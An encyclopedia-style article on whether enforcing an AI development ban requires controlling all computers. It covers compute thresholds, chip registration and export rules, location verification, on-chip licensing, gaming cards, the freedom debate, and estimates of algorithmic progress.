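# Restricting general-purpose computing to prevent unauthorized AI development

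## The argument that an AI ban leads to control of all computers

An AI ban forbids anyone to develop artificial intelligence (AI) above some level without permission. A state, a coalition of states or a dominant power could impose one. Many proposals for a ban come from people who fear that very capable AI could escape human control, though a government might also want one to keep its lead over rivals or protect its hold on power. Whoever enforces a ban has to deal with the fact that AI is software, and people own billions of machines that run software. At present, the most capable systems are developed in a fairly small number of very large data centers, and a ban could apply to those alone.

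Some critics expect the controls used to enforce an AI ban to spread to every laptop, phone and graphics card. They think this would end the general-purpose computer, a machine that can run any program its owner gives it, within its limits of speed and memory. Others think the rules can stay narrow. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares them to the American rules for controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection while most other people notice little.

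### What training and running a model require

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, computers pass enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, e.g. to answer a question, without changing the weights. Both consist of simple arithmetic on a huge scale, usually done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally developed to draw images on a screen.

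Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the same model then runs on a single cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers at once still takes whole data centers. Models are also easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

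Compute, or computing power, can mean a total number of operations or a rate. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The capacity of hardware is the number of these operations it can perform per second, often given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI work.

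A rule can set its compute threshold by the number of operations used in training or by the amount of hardware held in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that uses both. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside monitored sites. The hardware limit supports the training limit because sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, and about four years at half speed, which is closer to what real training achieves. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

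### Why regulators start with compute

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And the supply chain depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs when the paper appeared.

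Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties once someone publishes them. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A data center, by contrast, stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city, and that satellites can detect both the buildings and their transmission lines. The page concludes that states could halt AI development "with minimal impact on consumer hardware" if they act soon.

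An inspector who finds a data center still does not know what its chips are doing, and most large data centers do ordinary computing. The advantages of controlling AI through compute also apply mainly to large quantities of it. A gaming computer in a bedroom draws no unusual power, and its owner may have bought it with cash. Sastry and colleagues therefore advise governments to exclude small-scale computing, and consumer hardware as far as possible, from any controls on compute.

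### The argument in premises

The case that this advice cannot hold forever runs as follows.

1. The ban must hold for a long time.
2. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a forbidden capability falls.
3. Eventually ordinary devices have enough compute.
4. A device that can run any program can run a forbidden one.
5. So the ban must fail, stop the fall in the compute needed, or reach every device.

Supporters of a ban accept much of this argument. Scher and colleagues write that, if present trends continue, consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous", and that monitoring data centers would then no longer be enough. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that wants governments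 to be able to halt AI development. The admission deserves some weight because it counts against their own proposal.

How long a ban must last depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues have in mind a ban lasting decades, because nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than humans reliably do what people intend, and because they would want years of success before lifting the restrictions. They grant that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the danger substantially. A ban that short might well end before any personal computer was powerful enough to matter for AI development. Earlier controls on computers, in particular the American export limits of the 1990s and the restrictions in the Soviet bloc, show how long a government can maintain such controls and what the drawbacks are.

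Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. If a forbidden capability takes C operations today, an ordinary device can perform c operations in the time its owner is willing to wait, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then the device becomes sufficient after log(C/c) / log(r) years. A thousandfold gap closes in a little over six years if r is 3, and in less than two if r is 60. Faster consumer chips would shorten these times further.

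However, r might not stay the same under a ban. More compute lets researchers test more ideas, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so removing the large clusters should slow the discovery of better methods. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, and existing measurements of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing fast.

Counting operations also overstates what ordinary devices can do. Training needs a lot of memory and fast links between chips, so a thousand phones on home internet connections are much less useful than their combined speed suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model today would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, and puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. These figures suggest that dangerous home computers won't arrive soon, but they are weak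 evidence about whether such computers will arrive eventually. The human brain runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, which suggests that today's methods are far from any physical limit on efficiency. A government that waits until consumer chips are dangerous must then find a way to control the ones people already own.

The claim about programs rests on how computers work. Training a model is a long series of multiplications and additions, much like rendering a film or simulating the weather. The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. Whether that is right for AI depends on the specific tools: locked startup, which lets a device load only approved software; remote attestation, a signed report by which a device proves to a distant party what it is running; scanning on the device; and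 control over where people get their programs, as China practices it. Astral Codex Ten favors another tool, consumer chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI, perhaps with a tax or a tradable cap on the old kind until the new ones are ready. Owners of the new chips would need no license and face no inspection. But the rule would by then apply to the design of every new phone and laptop, which is part of what the critics predicted.

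In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list limits on the sale of personal computers and gaming GPUs, and possibly mandatory monitoring of some of them, among their measures. They rate the technological readiness of this measure as low, a grade they reserve for measures without a working prototype. They hope to exempt consumer machines, but the exemption would lapse if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous activities had come to need very little compute. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. They instead propose restricting research to keep the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI from falling.

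Failure is also less absolute than the argument implies. A ban that breaks down after twenty years has still delayed the forbidden system by twenty years, which may be enough for someone who wants time to solve a technical problem but is of little use to someone who thinks the system must never exist.

### New training, existing models and research

A good deal of confusion about the reach of a ban comes from treating three different activities as one.

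New training runs are the easiest to stop because they need the most hardware. The argument that a ban leads to control of all computers does not apply to them until the gap in computing power between data centers and desktop computers narrows.

If a model's weights are public and it fits on a small machine, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to keep people from using it. Withdrawing the model would not help much, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and no one has found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. In this case the escalation argument does not depend on decades of progress. The ban would have to cover small clusters as soon as the weights get out, and personal devices as soon as the model fits on them. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and the regime he describes lets people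 keep using today's models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, takes much less compute than the original run and can add abilities that the model's makers left out or tried to remove. Barnett and colleagues therefore list it as something authorities may need to restrict separately.

The compute requirement falls because of research into better algorithms. This research depends more on people and ideas than on machines, so the ways to control it are laws against certain work, limits on publication, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the number in the hundreds or low thousands, but adds that the world has tens of millions of software engineers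 and that the number of capable people could grow. These controls restrict speech and scientific freedom rather than the use of laptops. They become weaker once an AI system can do the research by itself, because anyone who runs it is then carrying out forbidden research, and a rule that covered a few thousand people has to cover inference.

### Who imposes the ban, and what they must prevent

An entrenched regime that fears for its survival has reason to forbid all capable AI outside its control. Even a modest model can write leaflets, translate banned books or explain how to get around a censor, and such models already run on small computers. The regime would therefore be concerned with personal devices from the start, regardless of what training costs. But it can tolerate some violations, since a few hobbyists with a hidden model are unlikely to bring it down. Sastry and colleagues, who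 favor some controls on compute, warn that governments can use such controls to entrench authoritarian rule.

A dominant state may want only to keep rivals away from the frontier, as the United States did with its "diffusion rule", which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. The rule capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it also kept even approved providers from building the very largest data centers in much of the world, above a size limit that would rise every year. According to the law firm Steptoe, authorized companies from the middle group of countries could buy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, a ceiling meant to keep those countries at least twelve months behind. The argument that a ban leads to control of all computers is much weaker when a state has this aim, because the forbidden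 capability rises with the frontier and a rival who can train last year's model on a laptop is still a year behind.

The same state may also worry about rogue actors, though. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to deter one another's destabilizing AI projects, but they also fear that AI skilled in hacking or virology will spread to rogue actors. The skill needed to design a pathogen does not rise from year to year, so a state that tries to deny everyone AI with that skill again faces a fixed threshold that becomes cheaper to reach.

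Of the groups that might restrict computing, a treaty coalition worried about safety would forbid the least but could tolerate the fewest violations. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they would allow self-driving cars, medical uses and existing chatbots. But since no one knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, they set the threshold low enough to cover models that companies already train. They regard a single superintelligence in a country outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A control that stops 99% of attempts would therefore be good enough for a censor or an export office, but the remaining 1% could defeat the purpose of the treaty.

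## Registering and licensing AI chips

The narrowest way to enforce an AI ban is to track data-center chips and leave other computers unrestricted. The mildest version is a register of who makes, owns and hosts the chips. Stricter versions add inspections and chips that report their location, and the strictest requires chips that stop working unless the authorities renew a license. As of December 2026, the United States applies some of these measures to chip exports, but the renewable license has only been proposed.

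### Registration from factory to data center

Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centers to register with the government. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and then delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, factories would also admit inspectors, so that officials learn how many chips of each type exist and who first bought them. Buyers such as Google would need further permission to resell chips. Data centers would have to pass inspections and protect themselves well against hackers. Those that train AI would also have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and someone would have to be able to prove that they run the code they claim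 to run.

Registering AI chips is mostly bookkeeping. The number of chips that left the factories should equal the number in registered buildings plus the number scrapped, and any gap tells officials how many are missing. A false report of scrapped chips would hide a theft, so the count needs physical checks. It also needs to include chips sold before the register opened. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

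Proving which code a chip runs is much harder than counting chips. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could later allow the data centers to reopen.

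### How many chips can stay unmonitored

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would check that developers of approved runs used only permitted methods, for instance from a published list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

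The table shows how long groups of H100s running at half speed would take to reach each threshold. The 760 chips in the last row match a limit in American export law, which appears in the next part.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 H100s | 15 days | 4 years |
| 760 H100s | 7 hours | 1 month |

In about two weeks, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could finish a training run that requires approval, and no inspector would see it. Below 10^24, the treaty relies largely on people obeying the law. Even the higher threshold is less secure than it appears in the table, because someone could link ten groups of sixteen chips in different buildings and have enough raw speed to reach 10^24 in five months. Slow connections between the buildings would make the run take considerably longer.

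### American rules on chip sales

Exporters need an American license to send advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles these licenses, refused applications by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this on January 15 with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to JD Supra, the rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and implements a policy that gives the government a 25% fee. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000.

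Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists several conditions the exporter must meet: sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory, checks on customers and safeguards against remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in its announcement that the Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers. Resale remains tightly restricted because BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports to China and transfers within it, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS therefore learns who is buying, how the buyer vets its customers and how fast the chips are, but much less about what the buyer computes with them.

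Astral Codex Ten cites these conditions to show that the Trump administration had quietly adopted rules at least as intrusive as Plan A's, with no outcry from the people who call Plan A dystopian. The comparison is only partly fair, because the rule covers exports to China and Macau and loosened a policy of near-total refusal. An American company that buys the same chips for a data center in Texas faces none of these conditions. The conditions show that officials can demand this information from chipmakers, but they are weak evidence of how people would react to a compulsory register in the United States.

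Critics also doubt that BIS can enforce the conditions. *New AI Chip Export Policy* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that no policy on selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe for the United States at once. It calculates that a million H200s would increase the AI compute China installs in a year by 250%.

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American response, in force since November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that work together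 over a network count as one. The requirement still applies after the chips are resold or put to a different use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

In ten months, American controls spread from chip buyers to the customers of foreign data centers, and to five more countries. This supports the view that such controls tend to grow. But the growth stayed within the data-center industry, and the threshold for rented compute is nearly fifty times the limit in the proposed treaty. A company with 760 H100s could complete a training run in about a month that the treaty would forbid. The American rule does little to prevent such a run because it is meant to slow Chinese rivals.

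Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. A tracker can show investigators the route of one suspicious shipment, but it does not cover the millions of chips in ordinary trade, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away.

### Inspections and location checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors can start work without new technology if the owner lets them into the building. They compare the chips in the racks with a list of those that should be there. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, because checking how someone uses a chip is unlikely to be reliable without it. Better on-chip controls would later reduce the number of visits.

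Inspection visits are expensive, and a chip can be moved the day after one. The main alternative is to verify the chip's approximate location remotely. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of t seconds means the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to defeat the system, for example by extracting the key and using it in a device at the permitted place.

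*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges location verification the best available method when inspectors follow up the leads. It says a trusted third party should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET thinks the cost would be significant but manageable, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not two neighboring data centers. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent it from abroad.

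Part of this system now exists. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and did not explain what happens to a company that refuses. The signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so they are not available for the H100, the older chip that the proposed treaty uses as its yardstick.

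The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The department could choose among location pings, periodic audits and other methods. These terms come from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman objects that periodic audits give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and says that nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States.

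The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia staff saying in technical talks that of course they could do it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia later required foreign cloud companies to use its own tool, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for recent chips. The bill is not yet law, but negotiators are considering it for the annual defense bill. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses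 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Chips that need a renewed license

On-chip licensing would stop a missing chip from working, whereas a location check only alerts officials that it is missing. The regulator issues a signed message that permits a specific chip to run for a certain time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down its allowance in protected memory, and slows or halts when none is left. Its owner then has to apply for another license, which a smuggler would not get. The regulator learns that the chip is still in use and roughly how much, but not what it computes.

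Suppose each license lets an H100 run at full speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. No single chip could then come near the treaty's limit, but 390 working together could perform 10^24 operations before their licenses ran out. The regulator must therefore also know which chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking how a cluster is connected, since training the most advanced models requires very fast links between chips. It also considers hardware that could report how much compute a training run used without revealing the model.

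Plan A goes further and would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in the data centers at any time. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the technology may be late and that cruder kill switches might be needed until it is ready. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that a mechanism built into the silicon could arrive in 2028 at the earliest, with Nvidia's Feynman generation, and only if Nvidia could make the changes right away. Changing the software on existing chips would be quicker, but Scher and colleagues observe that owners could decline to install the update.

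Nvidia has opposed the idea on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states. The objection is serious, because someone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who controlled the halting mechanism could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI companies. Plan A deliberately accepts part of this risk because each superpower's ability to stop the other's data centers is supposed to deter both from breaking the deal.

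### Where gaming cards fall

A government must define AI chips before it can register them. Astral Codex Ten offers price as a rough test, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and a cheaper computer cannot contain one. But price is a poor guide to what a chip can do. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Gaming cards are still worse for training large models, and IAPS expected a data-center GPU to be about three times as fast at that task in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

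American export law, as IAPS describes it, separates gaming cards from data center chips by purpose. The best gaming cards need a license for China but qualify for an exception because their makers do not design or market them for data centers. According to news reports cited by IAPS, Chinese workshops refit gaming cards with better memory or a shape that suits servers. IAPS nevertheless advised BIS to keep the distinction for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It also recommended denying the exception to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI work, so the license requirement would cover more consumer cards as they improved.

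The study also simulated how many gaming cards China could stockpile by 2035. A well-funded effort might gather hundreds of thousands or even millions, and stricter enforcement would cut this to about a third. China could use the stockpile to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but it would provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. IAPS made these forecasts before GPT-5 existed, so the quantities deserve little confidence now. In any case, they describe a national purchasing campaign, which officials could notice and which has little in common with a hobbyist buying a card.

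A limit on total performance would handle gaming cards better than a list of chip models. If one card does a third of the work of an H100, the treaty's limit of sixteen H100s equals about 48 cards, and Yudkowsky and Soares's limit equals about 24. Nobody who plays games at home would come close to either limit. A film studio or a cryptocurrency miner might exceed them, and would then have to register machines that have nothing to do with AI.

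### The dispute over freedom

Few people in this dispute object to checking who buys AI chips in bulk. The disagreement is about later steps that would let officials see what the chips are doing or stop them.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes two ways regulation can do harm. It can deprive people of the thing it regulates, or its enforcement can expand the power of the state, as the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and sees no reason why paperwork for chip factories should cause the second kind of harm. He compares the plan to the rules for medicines, under which a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, though he admits that these rules annoy doctors and patients and contribute to shortages. Plan A would, he estimates, move the chip industry from about the 50th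 to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated. He considers the plan's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 a real loss of freedom.

The analogy with medicine regulation works well for manufacturing, since there are fewer AI chip factories than drug factories and bigger companies own them. It works less well after the sale, because a chip lasts for years and can change owners many times, while a pill is used once. Medicine regulators also tolerate some diversion to the black market, which a treaty coalition afraid of even one superintelligence could not. Pharmacy regulation is mild partly because other agencies handle illegal supply, using raids and searches. However, a register of data centers would hold much less information about private citizens than pharmacy databases, which record individual patients and can be consulted by every doctor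 in the state.

David Schneider-Joseph, who advised the American government on chip export controls, criticizes another common comparison, between AI chips and uranium. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* he writes that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure that all of it goes to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so strict control of them intrudes on their users. He spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the very risky uses and keep the others private, and concluded that there is probably none. He also argues that whoever ran such controls would have great power over a vital resource and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, a danger he considers especially high while democracies are weakening.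 He still accepts some export controls and customer checks.

The physics of uranium supports him. Fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%, so an inspector can measure how close a stockpile is to weapons grade, and a cheat needs time to enrich it further. A data center, however, can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading a different program. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with monitored chips might break the agreement quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories could add a decade or more to the time a country would need to do so, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips running so that people could continue using existing AI.

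Still, a ban on new training does not require officials to recognize every dangerous use of AI. Inspectors would first establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed for weeks, quite unlike running a chatbot, so inspectors might be able to tell the difference without reading anyone's conversations. Companies that rent whole clusters would lose more privacy than people who chat with a model. This answer to Schneider-Joseph holds only while no existing model is dangerous to run, since the ban would otherwise have to cover running existing models too.

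They also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence stayed under control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, and note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

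This reply is persuasive to the extent that one expects superintelligence soon. For someone who doubts it, the controls would concentrate power as soon as they took effect, in order to prevent a concentration that is only hypothetical. The safeguards are also weakest for the treaty's executive council, which would start with two members, the United States and China. Each would watch the other for secret AI projects but would have little reason to object to how the other treats its own citizens. Plan A tries to spread power by making AI companies publish their research, so that others with similar compute can catch up. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open-weight models but not the duty to publish.

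## How enforcement grows harder as AI needs less compute

Algorithmic progress would weaken the proposed treaty's limits of 10^24 FLOP for a training run and sixteen H100s for unmonitored hardware. If the limits stayed fixed, the best model anyone could legally train would improve every year, and someone cheating would need less and less hidden hardware to train a forbidden one.

### How long a forbidden training run takes

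The time T that someone needs to train a model with a given capability is

T = C / (g^y × n × P × u)

C is the number of operations needed to reach the capability with today's methods, and g is the factor by which better methods and data reduce that number each year. The run starts y years from now on n chips, each with a peak speed of P operations per second. Training never reaches that peak, so u is the fraction of it that the chips achieve.

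If an AI capability takes 10^24 operations to develop today, sixteen H100 chips would need about five years, running at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second each. If the number of operations required falls to a third each year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, and the same sixteen chips could finish in about 67 days.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best gaming card of 2025, peaks at about 2 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, one card would need about 396 years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations today. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same card could train one in a year after 5.4 years of progress. That would take 2.6 years of progress at a factor of 10, and 1.5 years at a factor of 60.

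A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today is well short of the frontier, so the table also includes a harder case. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, though it labels the figure speculative.

| Operations needed today | Hardware | Training time today | Years until training takes one year (g = 3) | g = 10 | g = 60 |
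|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 H100s | 5 years | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10^24 | 1 gaming card | 396 years | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 16 H100s | 2,480 years | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1 gaming card | 198,000 years | 11.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

These dates depend much more on g than on the hardware estimates. A tenfold error in C, P or u moves them by about two years if g is 3 and by about seven months if g is 60.

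The formula leaves out several things, most of which favor the enforcer. The most important is memory. A common way of training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight. Once the required run has shrunk to one year on the gaming card, it consists of about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which by the usual rule of thumb suits a model with about 4.6 billion weights. That model would need about 70 gigabytes of memory, and the RTX 5090 has 32. Its owner could move part of the work to the computer's main memory, but that would slow training greatly. The owner would also need a very large collection of text. Finally, the formula counts only the final run, not the failed attempts that normally come before it.

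Better chips would bring the dates forward. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. If gaming cards improved at that rate, the 5.4 years would shrink to 4.2.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of g for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7.

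The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which gives a g of about 3. They looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates: a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 from a study of falling AI prices.

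The figure of 60, the top of the range that Barnett cites, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and the slope gives the yearly gain. The median gain is 16× per year. The figure of 60 is an average across levels, which the author weighted by personal judgment. The author forecast a gain of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2× and 200×.

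Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author, who helped produce some of the estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Most of the period Ho and colleagues studied predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models made training roughly ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a reliable trend for it.

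The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Statistical models that use all the data at once avoid such absurd results but rely on strong assumptions. One of them, from 2025, gives a g of 6 by its main method and 20 by an alternative. It assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate as much as nine times too high.

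The estimated contribution of better methods also depends on the test and the level of performance chosen. Better methods seem to have contributed little if early models could have reached that level with slightly more compute, and nearly everything if early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. Developers who tune their models to well-known tests also make progress look faster than it is.

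The most important factor for a ban is whether another developer has already trained a model with the capability in question. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method known as distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of g usually count only the compute used to train the small model. If a ban prevents the first dangerous model, nobody can distill it, so the highest estimates of g do not apply. They are a better guide to how little compute people would need to reproduce what existing models do.

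### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Some improvements help a large training run much more than a small one. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper led by Hans Gundlach, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending such trends to 10^23 operations implies that efficiency improves by an average factor of 2.23 a year. But the experiments stopped at 10^18, so that figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

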